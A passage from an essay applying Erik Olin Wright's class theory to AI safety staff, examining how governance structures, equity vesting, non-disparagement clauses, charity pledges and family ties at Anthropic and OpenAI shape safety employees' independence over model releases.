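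Employees have a small part in this arrangement. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the planned employee stock would provide tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, describes one such vote. When the Trust picks a particular "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can reject the decision and put it to a staff vote. If Ana worked at Anthropic, she could vote in such a dispute, but she would still have no vote on a release.

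Wright's account of unbundled ownership fits this structure well. The trustees can choose directors, as owners normally do, but the prospectus describes them as "financially disinterested". Their power over the board doesn't make them capitalists in Wright's sense, because it gives them no claim on the profits. Ordinary Class A shareholders have a claim on the profits but almost no influence over how the company makes them.

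The trustees could also lose their power. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders can dissolve the Trust if a majority of the shareholder vote supports them. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model a few months for extra tests. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that is a slow and drastic way to delay one model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions.

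Dario Amodei holds several of these positions at once. As chief executive he decides on releases with the Responsible Scaling Officer, as a director he oversees the chief executive, and as a founder he helps control the Class F share. The officer's power over releases looks substantial in the policy alone, but the officer has no comparable position outside the job.

### Superalignment and the missing computing power

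OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how much control over investment can matter. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

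Sutskever also sat on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so on paper he had more power than any safety manager. But Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, report that 91% of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. He returned, and Sutskever left the board. An independent review concluded that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust, not over safety, so the dispute was not simply a contest between safety and profit. Still, it shows that a board's legal power has little effect if most of the staff refuse to work under its decision.

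Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for more. In the terms Wright used in the 1970s, the two leaders controlled labour but not physical capital. They could tell researchers which experiments to run, but other people decided whether the team got enough processors to run them.

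OpenAI then moved the remaining researchers into other teams. Later that month, its board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. He left the committee in September 2024, when it became an independent oversight body. It is the Superalignment team's nearest successor in the company's structure, but it took over none of the team's research. Its members are a small group of directors who can stop a release, which the Superalignment staff had no power to do.

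The promise of a share of the computing power secured by July 2023 had a weakness that a better-written policy might avoid. The amount was fixed, so even if the company had delivered all of it, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more. If a developer had 100,000 processors on the day of the promise and 400,000 two years later, 20% of the first figure would be only 5% of the second.

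### Manager or inspector?

The power to stop a release is hard to place in Wright's scheme, because managers exercise an owner's power to put assets to use, while a veto keeps an asset idle. If Chitra had a veto, she might resemble a government safety inspector more than a manager.

Wright observed that factory owners may run their machines only if the machines meet the state's safety and pollution rules, and that in a highly unionised industry owners may have to hire union members to operate them. He concluded that part of the property right has passed from the capitalist to a collective body, and described such property as partly "socialized". An inspector who shuts down a machine exercises the part of the right that the owner no longer has.

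An owner who may run a machine may also leave it idle, and can pay someone to decide when to do so. Banks employ credit officers to refuse bad loans, and no one thinks this makes the officers part owners of the bank. An employee's veto limits the owner's control only if the employee can keep the machine idle when the owner wants it running.

Anthropic's recent pauses don't meet that test. By November 2026 it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These were costly decisions in a close race, and safety staff may have argued for them. But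 Amodei announced them as the company's own choice, so they show that people who control investment can use it for safety, but not whether a safety manager could have forced the same delay on an unwilling chief executive.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to a manager than to an inspector. The officer is an employee and shares the decision with the chief executive. The two also propose changes to the policy together, subject to approval by the board after it consults the Trust, whereas a government inspector doesn't negotiate the safety code with the factory's owner. Anthropic has also loosened the policy. It previously committed to bring the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels whatever competitors did, but it now says it can't follow its recommendations for the whole industry on its own. An officer who could once object that a safeguard was missing may now have to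 argue that the benefits of release don't justify the risks, which a chief executive can more easily dispute.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to an inspector, because a state official holds a written record of its powers and could object if the company withdrew them. The committee is still not fully independent. Aprill pointed out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

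Outside evaluators are more independent but have less power. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was permanently opening its safety practices to them, and Amodei describes their access as similar to an employee's. This access lets them find a problem and perhaps publicise it, but not stop a release. Anthropic also requires that the organisations and people who formally review its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company. Chitra could not meet that condition at her own employer, and neither could most of the experts who write such reports if they own shares.

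A veto would also give Chitra bargaining power. She could agree to a release on condition that her team first got three weeks of computing power for further tests, which would give her some influence over investment. Managers routinely trade approval for resources in this way, though an honest inspector can't.

A safety executive whose veto the chief executive can withdraw is best classed as a manager with an unusual task. Wright's theory suggests that, when the chief executive insists, she would give way more often than someone whose veto has outside protection. If executives in her position regularly held up profitable releases against the chief executive's wishes, dependence on the employer would matter less than the theory implies.

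### Ethics staff with responsibility but no veto

Technology companies employed people to worry about the effects of their products for years before most of them had a team for catastrophic risk. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied these employees in Silicon Valley in *Owning Ethics* (2019) and called them "ethics owners". Ethics owners were responsible for turning public criticism into changes inside the company, but they had to work within assumptions their colleagues already held, such as that technical problems have technical solutions and that the market limits what a company can do. They could therefore win support for a better testing tool more easily than for a decision not to sell a product.

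In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues found similar obstacles by interviewing technology workers who were trying to build ethics into products. Companies put launch dates first and rewarded measurable results, but ethical improvements often couldn't be measured. These workers had little formal authority, so they relied on working relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. Those who raised concerns therefore took a personal risk.

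Google's ethical AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell experienced that risk. In 2020 they worked on a paper about the dangers of large language models, which Google was building. Feldman and colleagues recount that a manager insisted the Google researchers withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would resign at a later date if she did not get one. Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, which she described as a firing. It dismissed Mitchell about two months later, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules. Feldman and colleagues suspect that Google was looking for a reason to dismiss her, but their evidence is mainly the timing.

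Gebru and Mitchell had led their team together, so both were supervisors, but this gave them no authority over what Google let their researchers publish. The leaders of Superalignment similarly had subordinates but depended on others for something their work required.

These findings may not fully apply to safety staff in 2026, for two reasons. The interviewees volunteered, and people frustrated at work may be more willing to talk. Some developers have also since added safety reviews to their release procedures, which gives someone like Ben a formal role that many ethics owners lacked. But the studies help identify what to ask about that role, starting with whether the developer delays a launch when he objects.

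### Outside job offers

Gebru and Mitchell still had their skills after they lost their jobs. Gebru founded a research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scarce skill brings high pay, partly as a skill rent, and people with a lot to lose may prefer to keep quiet. But it also brings offers from other employers, which make speaking up less risky. For example, Anthropic hired Leike to lead a new safety team in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site.

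A loyalty rent, by contrast, is tied to the job, so an employee who leaves loses it. If Chitra's pay includes a large premium for commitment, while Ana's reflects only her rare ability to test models for deception, Ana risks less pay by objecting, leaving shares aside. But she has much less power than Chitra to do anything about the release.

Employers may also change their behaviour to attract people like Ana. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the same practice. If he is right, safety-minded recruits can influence several developers without holding authority at any of them.

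Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) gives a reason to doubt part of it. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may cite a safety practice to help them get the job. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. But the candidates' motive matters for Wright's theory, because someone who cites safety to please a new employer is showing early loyalty to that employer rather than independence from it.

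Competition for AI researchers has been intense. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The investment firm SignalFire reported the same year that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. This could be because many of them preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, or because Anthropic was growing faster. Both reports concern AI staff in general, and a company may pay much less for someone who finds reasons to delay its models than for someone who can improve them.

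The law affects how easily researchers can move to a competitor. California courts refuse to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after they leave. British courts can enforce them if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff for up to a year while continuing to pay them. Full pay limits the financial harm, but in a field that changes within months, a year away could make a researcher's knowledge much less valuable. A researcher in London may therefore be less free to object than an equally skilled one in San Francisco.

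Many outside offers also come from other developers. Marx observed in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) that a worker can leave an individual capitalist but not the whole class of capitalists. Researchers who need the newest models and a great deal of computing power are largely in the same position with AI developers. Ana could leave a careless employer for a more careful one, but a competitor's offer would help little if she thinks every developer is moving too fast. A university or charity may not be able to give her the models and computing power her experiments need.

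A credible threat to leave does not always favour safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had scarce skills and a promise of jobs at Microsoft, which helped make their threat to resign credible. They used that threat to bring back the chief executive their board had dismissed.

Departures can also weaken the people who stay. When Leike moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a senior critic who knew its systems. A company can lose its most determined safety staff one by one, even if each of them makes a sensible choice, and its next release review will have fewer people likely to object.

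AI may eventually make these skills less scarce. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the point at which its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost of employing them. A developer that reached it would have much less reason to fear a researcher's resignation or to match a competitor's offer. Ana would lose most of her bargaining power just as the company's models became able to speed up AI research. Anthropic warns that this speedup could make every other threat it lists develop very quickly.

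## How equity ties safety staff to the employer

If AI made Ana's skills less scarce, her salary might fall, but any shares she owned could rise, because the same advance would probably make the company more valuable. Employees with shares are both workers and owners, so they hold two class locations at once. Wright called this a multiple class location, one of the five complications he described. Vesting adds a temporal class location, because people who expect to own shares next year have a reason to protect them now.

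### Owning shares without running the company

A capitalist in Wright's sense both runs production and takes the profit. Chitra's shares give her a claim on the profit but almost no say in how the company is run. In a company worth $1 trillion, her $50 million would be a 0.005% stake, so even if every share carried a vote, her votes would hardly ever decide anything. At Anthropic, where the founders have a controlling vote, her votes would count for even less. Her influence over releases comes from her job and would end if she resigned, but she would still lose money whenever the share price fell.

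Wright also counted shares in companies other than the employer. Many people own some through a pension, but their money is usually spread over hundreds of companies. If Ana has $100,000 in a fund that invests 3% of its money in her employer, a 5% fall in the employer's share price costs her $150. Equity pay, by contrast, concentrates an employee's savings in the one company whose decisions the employee may influence.

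Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so its staff can profit from their shares only if the price rises. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors may therefore accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, but nobody compensates employees for the value their shares lose as a result.

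### Waiting for shares to vest

Wright's account of temporal locations is about people who expect to be promoted. Vesting extends this idea to people whose jobs stay the same. Ana will do the same job in month twelve as in month ten, but she will own $500,000 more in shares. Her future as an owner is uncertain in the way Wright described, since the company could dismiss her in month eleven.

The wait for shares to vest rarely ends after four years, because many technology companies give staff new grants every year. Suppose Ben receives $1 million of shares each year, vesting evenly over four years. Once he has been there for four years, he will always have unvested shares to lose by leaving, worth $2.5 million just after each new grant and $1.5 million just before the next.

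Employees lose their unvested shares if they leave or are dismissed, whatever the reason, which discourages them from quitting or risking dismissal. Once shares have vested, their owner has a reason to avoid anything that would lower the share price, whether or not they still work for the company.

### The cost of a delay and the cost of leaving

Suppose the three employees succeed in delaying the release, and the delay cuts the share price by 5%. The table compares each employee's loss from the delay with their loss from resigning. It excludes salaries and any other influences on the share price.

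| | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Loss if a delay cuts the price by 5% | Loss on resigning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Ana** | $0 | $2 million | $100,000 | $2 million |
| **Ben** | $2 million | $2 million | $200,000 | $2 million |
| **Chitra** | $50 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

Resigning would cost Ana twenty times as much as a delay would, and Ben ten times as much. Chitra could resign without losing any shares, but a delay would cost her more than Ana's entire grant. Chitra would still have $47.5 million left, whereas Ana's grant may be most of what Ana expects to own, so the dollar figures alone can't show who would feel the loss more.

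An objection may not delay the release, and the person who makes it may keep their job, so it is better to multiply each loss by its probability. Suppose Ana's objection has a 10% chance of causing the delay and a 5% chance of getting her dismissed. Her expected loss is then about 0.10 × $100,000 + 0.05 × $2 million = $110,000. Ben has more influence at the release review. If his objection has a 30% chance of causing the delay and a 3% chance of getting him dismissed, his expected loss is about 0.30 × $200,000 + 0.03 × $2 million = $120,000. If Chitra's advice has a 60% chance of causing the delay, her expected loss is 0.60 × $2.5 million = $1.5 million, however likely she is to lose her job.

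I chose these probabilities only for illustration, but some of the pattern doesn't depend on them. Most of Ana's expected loss comes from the risk of dismissal, while all of Chitra's comes from the chance that the company follows her advice. A credible promise not to punish objectors would therefore help Ana a great deal but wouldn't reduce Chitra's expected loss. To do that, the company would have to limit her shareholding or give the decision to someone who owns no shares.

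Shares can also give people a reason to favour delay. If an early release might cause an accident that halves the share price, a shareholder who cares only about money should accept a 5% loss from delaying when the chance of that accident is above 10%. At a 2% chance, the expected fall is only 1%, so the same shareholder would prefer to release, even if the accident would kill thousands of people, because only its effect on the price counts. The price also can't fall below zero, so shares give no more reason to avoid a catastrophe than to avoid an accident that only bankrupts the company.

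### A clause against criticism

Now suppose the employment contract lets the company cancel vested shares if someone who has left criticises it in public.

| | Resign quietly | Resign and criticise, without the clause | Resign and criticise, with the clause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Ana** | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Ben** | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| **Chitra** | $0 | $0 | $50 million |

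The clause makes no difference to Ana, because she has no vested shares to lose. It doubles Ben's loss. Chitra could previously leave and say what she liked without losing any shares, though criticism that lowered the share price by 5% would cost her $2.5 million. Under the clause, criticism would cost her all $50 million. The clause thus most affects the people who have been there longest and probably know most about the company's decisions.

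Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or signed it and then broke it. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in May of that year that the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even to mention that the agreement existed. Documents that Piper published a few days later showed that the company had given some people only seven days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged, which would have left them with shares they could not easily sell.

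Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, although by his estimate he stood to lose about $1.7 million in equity, at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was in roughly Ben's position under the clause, although Ben would also lose $2 million of unvested shares. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that such a clause can fail even when it threatens most of what a family owns. We can't tell from his case how often the clause succeeded, because people who signed were not allowed to say so.

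Altman said after the first report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, although Piper found his signature on company documents that contained similar powers. Later in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return, and said it would remove the ban from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo was therefore free to criticise the company without losing his vested equity.

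Individual exit agreements are private, so these public promises are the best available guide to OpenAI's current terms. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had never tied vested equity to a ban on criticism. It said it had put such bans in severance agreements but would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, gives safety staff some protection that does not depend on a company's promise. It bars large developers from using contracts to stop employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Ana, Ben and Chitra would all qualify. But the law does not protect posts on social media, and it may not cover a researcher who trains models and has no responsibility for risk.

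Resignations at OpenAI before May 2024 are therefore poor evidence of what its staff thought. Someone who left quietly may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet about a serious one to avoid losing, say, $2 million of shares. Researchers who compare public criticism across companies would need to know the terms of each company's exit agreement at the time.

### Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a real case of someone leaving just before vesting. He told Mills that he had been there four months and that employees must stay six for their stock to vest. Like Ana, he could have waited two months. He also said he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation.

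Giving up the shares helped Coxon's argument. Critics of AI companies often suspect that warnings about dangerously powerful AI are a form of advertising, and his resignation post, which had over 115 million views when Mills reported on it, denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt. If he had still owned Anthropic shares, readers could have suspected him of promoting them. Employees who want the public to believe them when they leave may therefore have a reason to go before their shares vest. But this is expensive, and a less prominent employee might give up just as much without anyone noticing.

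Coxon still had a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. This complicates his position, because his post, which Harici (2026) reproduces, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". His shares could lose value if the warning led to limits on all developers, or rise if it mainly damaged Anthropic and OpenAI gained customers. His criticism of both companies makes it unlikely that he wanted to help OpenAI.

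He was not a member of the safety staff either. By his own account, he had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His case shows that unvested shares do not always keep a researcher from resigning over safety. It is weak evidence about whether they usually do, because colleagues who decided to wait another two months would not have made the news.

Developers have been shortening the waiting period before equity starts to vest. OpenAI cut its period for new staff from twelve months to six in 2025, and in December of that year The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped it altogether. The change was meant to attract recruits, but it also means that staff who resign early lose less equity. If Ana's four-year schedule had no waiting period, about $417,000 of her $2 million would have vested by month ten, so she would lose about $1.58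 million by resigning then instead of the full $2 million.

### What the Anthropic listing changed

Before November 2026, Anthropic's employees could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. In 2025, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported one such sale, in which each employee with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, worth no more than $2 million. If Chitra had worked there, she would still have owned at least $48 million of shares after selling the maximum.

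The listing on 19 November made the shares tradable and made many employees rich. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If the estimate includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the others average at most about $17 million. Some early employees must own far more than that, and many recent recruits far less, so neither average describes a typical member of the safety staff.

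The employees could not sell all their shares at once, because lock-up agreements restrict sales after a listing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), directors, former employees, consultants and staff other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of the group's restricted shares from the first trading day. This came to about 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price of $83.

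MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later dates from the prospectus. Up to 303 million more shares held by staff and other investors become available on 15 December and again on 5 January, then up to 353 million on 19 January and on 2 February. A further 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company publishes its 2026 results, and the rest become available in stages over the next year.

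Under these rules, Chitra could have sold $5 million of shares on the first day. A 5% fall would then have cost her $2.25 million instead of $2.5 million. Her independence would have grown mainly because she had $5 million before tax that she would keep regardless of any release decision. Her tie to the share price should weaken further as each restriction ends, if she sells. If equity makes executives reluctant to delay a release, those who sell most of their shares in 2027 should become more willing to delay one than those who keep theirs.

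Even without a lock-up, safety staff can't always sell their shares when they want to, because US law forbids trading on important nonpublic information about a company. Suppose a researcher finds that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the finding delays the model's release. She can't sell her shares before investors learn of the delay, so she bears any loss the finding causes.

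A plan that fixes in advance when someone will sell shares, and how many, can reduce this problem by preventing them from choosing when to sell after seeing a test result. AskFuzz, a news aggregator, relayed a report in The Information that Anthropic was considering such plans for all employees and might make them compulsory. If Chitra's plan sold a fixed number of shares every month, a delay would still cost her money on the shares she had not yet sold, but she could not postpone the announcement and the damage until after a sale.

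The share price can also affect how people see the cost of a delay. Before the listing, outside investors mostly revalued Anthropic when it raised money, so nobody could say what a month's delay had cost. Now everyone can check the price on the day a delay is announced. Tallarita, the law professor, told NPR that the stock price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, which would give investors a reason to pressure the company. But the price also moves for many other reasons. According to MarketWatch, it fell 21%, from $111.50 at the opening on the first day to $88.30 at the close on the second. A holder of shares worth $50 million at the opening price would have lost more than $10 million, four times what a delay costs Chitra in the example.

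A large fall of this kind could make a 5% loss seem trivial. It could also make employees more anxious about any further bad news. Which effect is stronger is a psychological question that Wright's theory does not cover.

### Stock options and whistleblowing in other industries

The best evidence on whether equity keeps employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options held by employees below the level of top executives at companies whose shareholders had sued them over false financial reports. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $80 and the share trades at $100, using the option brings a gain of $20. A 5% fall in the share price, to $95, cuts that gain by 25%, to $15. Employees with options therefore gain a great deal when false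 reports keep the share price high, and lose a great deal when someone exposes the reports.

The study covered 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), the cases spanned 1,243 company-years of alleged violations, and the comparison group was every company in a large database of executive pay that faced no such allegation.

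According to Posner's (2016) summary, the accused companies gave ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares during the alleged violations, against 1.62% at the comparison companies. The accused companies had granted 2.17% before the violations began, and granted 1.67% after the violations became public. Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted 1.37%, while those where nobody did had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. Employees' accumulated options showed a similar gap, at 3.47% of shares where someone blew the whistle and 6.14% where nobody did.

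These differences are large, and the rise during violations is suggestive because it is measured against the same companies' past. But Call and colleagues could not observe why any employee spoke up or kept quiet, and they called their evidence circumstantial. Sloan agreed in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found the results puzzling in several respects, and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. For example, small companies may give away a larger share of their stock because they are short of cash, and they also have fewer employees who could blow the whistle, which would produce much the same averages.

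In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that when companies gave ordinary employees more options, they also did more to make their profits look better. They changed real business activities, such as the timing of spending, rather than adjusting the accounts. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the result. Setting a launch date is also a real business decision, so this finding may be more relevant to safety staff than findings about accounting fraud. The relation was weaker at companies under closer monitoring, which suggests that outside evaluators could offset some of the effect of equity.

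Vesting may not work as the example assumes. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman in which people with restricted stock, which they could not yet sell, were more willing to blow the whistle than people with unrestricted stock. A plausible reason is that people who can sell tomorrow may profit if the truth stays hidden until then. People who have to wait three years will probably still own the shares when it comes out, so they have a reason to deal with the problem early.

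The same reasoning could apply to Ana's test result. If the danger is likely to become public before most of her shares vest, she has a financial reason to report it now, as long as she wouldn't lose her job for it. Her unvested shares then give her a reason to report the danger, because she can't sell them yet, and a reason to stay silent, because she could lose them if she is dismissed.

Another finding suggests that the listing could make Anthropic's staff more outspoken. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* cites earlier research that found employees of private companies are less likely to blow the whistle than employees of public ones. That may be because public companies have stricter reporting rules and more shareholders who want to know, so it is not clear that a newly listed AI developer would see the same difference.

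All these studies concern fraud, which limits how well they apply to safety staff. False accounts are illegal, and exposing them directly lowers the share price. A model that one researcher considers too dangerous may be legal to release, and colleagues with the same shares may honestly disagree about the danger. Equity could therefore affect safety judgements more than decisions to report fraud, because a person with money at stake can more easily find a respectable reason to say nothing. But safety staff are also paid to report problems, whereas an accountant who reports fraud usually goes against the boss's wishes.

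Since August 2011, people who report securities fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission have also been able to receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. By October 2016, as Posner notes, the largest award was over $30 million. An award that size would more than replace Ben's grant. SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic dangers but offers them no reward.

### Wealth as a source of independence

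A critic of this argument could reply that equity eventually makes safety staff more independent, because someone with enough money to retire can tell the chief executive that a model is unsafe without worrying about rent. On this view, the least independent employee is a new recruit with a mortgage and no shares.

This is partly right. If Chitra sold $5 million of shares and earned 4% a year on the proceeds, she would have $200,000 a year before tax without working. Dismissal would threaten her status and influence but not her standard of living. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon's OpenAI shares may have helped him too, because he could keep them while giving up another company's equity.

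If Chitra keeps $45 million in the company, however, a delay will still cost her over $2 million, even though she can afford to be dismissed. She is independent of both her salary and the share price only if she sells. A developer that wanted frank advice from its safety executive could encourage her to sell, but companies more often require senior executives to own shares so that they share the owners' interests. That policy makes sense for a sales director, but for someone whose job is to find reasons to delay a profitable release, it creates a conflict of interest that the company then has to manage.

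Money can also change what people want to protect. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told NPR that the new wealth at Anthropic would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Amodei argued the opposite at the listing, saying that a stronger financial position would strengthen the company's resolve to do the right thing. His argument concerns the company, which could now survive a long delay more easily, but each employee will not necessarily find it easier to recommend one.

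Comparing safety staff who have stayed in their jobs would test the independence argument in a way that the resignations alone can't. If wealth makes people freer, those who have sold many shares should object more often than those who have sold few. If they object less often, wealth may instead have made them comfortable, which is closer to Wright's claim that the dominant class can buy off opposition in the middle.

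### Shares promised to charity

Some of the equity will not make its owners richer, because they have promised to give it away. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to matching those donations. The amounts are large enough to matter to investors. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the wealth that nonprofits were about to receive and a non-cash expense in the figures that Anthropic gave prospective shareholders.

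Suppose Chitra has pledged 80% of her shares, or $40 million, to charities and keeps the other $10 million. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost her $500,000 and the charities $2 million. Wright defined class interests as the material interests, such as income, security and working conditions, that people have because of their class location. The $500,000 clearly counts under this definition, but the $2 million does not, or at least not in the same way, because Chitra was never going to spend it on herself.

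Yet the pledge may not make her care less about the share price. Rich people usually get little extra benefit from another million dollars, but a charity can go on buying medicine or malaria nets. Suppose the company matches her gift share for share, so that the 5% fall costs the charities $4 million in all. If $5,000 saves a life, that money could save 800 people, which a sincere donor may find harder to give up than a new house.

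A donor who counts the lives her money could save should also count the lives the delay could save. If the delay reduces the chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people by one percentage point, it saves 1,000 lives on average, and Chitra should still recommend it. But the $4 million appears in the share price the same day, while the one percentage point is an estimate that colleagues can dispute. She could persuade herself that the estimate is too high, and she would have both a generous and a selfish motive for doing so.

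Much depends on whether she has already transferred the shares. A promise to give money away later is usually hard to enforce, and people who become rich sometimes find reasons to keep more than they intended. Once the shares belong to a charity, she can't take them back. Transferring them would also limit how much she could lose under a clause against criticizing the company. If she had given away $40 million of shares free of any such condition, the company could cancel only the $10 million she still owned.

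Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). When Anthropic listed, Moskovitz said that AI was moving too fast and that the company and its competitors should slow down. His case shows that someone can give up the personal gain from a large stake and then argue for a policy that might reduce its value. But he is an investor, not an employee, and was already a billionaire, so his case can't show how a pledge affects safety staff.

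The charities may still depend on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, and some of Anthropic's staff are likely to give to the same cause. An AI safety charity that expects $10 million of Anthropic shares next year has a financial reason to hope the price stays high, even if none of its staff has ever owned a share. Selling donated shares as soon as they arrive would end that dependence only for gifts already received.

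### Married to a founder

Family can also tie safety staff to the share price, in what Wright called a mediated class location. At Anthropic, the best-known family tie is between Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Both are founders with large stakes, so their relationship adds little to the interest each already has in the share price.

Holden Karnofsky's position is a clearer example. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and has publicly disclosed the marriage and the resulting financial interest. Fortune reported in February 2025 that he had joined Anthropic the month before to work on its safety planning, including the Responsible Scaling Policy. If each founder's stake is worth at least $20 billion, a 5% fall would reduce his wife's by at least $1 billion.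 Even after she had given away 80% of her stake, the household would lose at least $200 million, far more than most employees could lose on their own shares.

The marriage does not show that his judgement about safety is wrong, and he had worried about the dangers of AI for years before he joined the company. His disclosure also lets colleagues and readers take the interest into account. But the remedies that would help Chitra would do little for him, because even if he sold all his own shares or resigned, his household would still lose money whenever Anthropic's share price fell.

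## Whether concern for safety is a class interest

Shares, loyalty rents and family ties all give safety staff reasons to go along with their employer. They don't explain why anyone in such a job would want to delay a release. If class location is to explain divided loyalty, it has to account for that pull as well, and the natural place to look for it is the worker's side of the job. The argument would then run as follows:

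1. A contradictory class location gives a person two opposed sets of material interests, an owner's and a worker's.
2. The owner's interests pull towards the employer, and so towards release.
3. The worker's interests pull towards safety.
4. The class location of safety staff therefore explains their divided loyalty.

Wright supplied the first step. Anyone who applies his concept to safety staff has to add the other three, and the hardest to defend is the claim that a worker's interests favour safety.

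### Two sets of interests

Wright (1978) wrote in *Varieties of Marxist Conceptions of Class Structure* that people in contradictory locations share class interests with two classes but "have interests identical to neither". He called them "objectively torn", which suggests that the conflict exists whether or not they feel it. For example, a rule that made dismissals harder would protect Ben's job but weaken his control over his team, so his interests would conflict even if he had never thought about the rule.

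In the 1984 article, however, Wright said that people in the middle have contradictory interests specifically with respect to the main class struggle in capitalist society, between labour and capital. A dispute about how long to test a model isn't obviously part of that struggle. Ben's interests as a manager and as an employee may conflict over dismissals and still coincide on a release.

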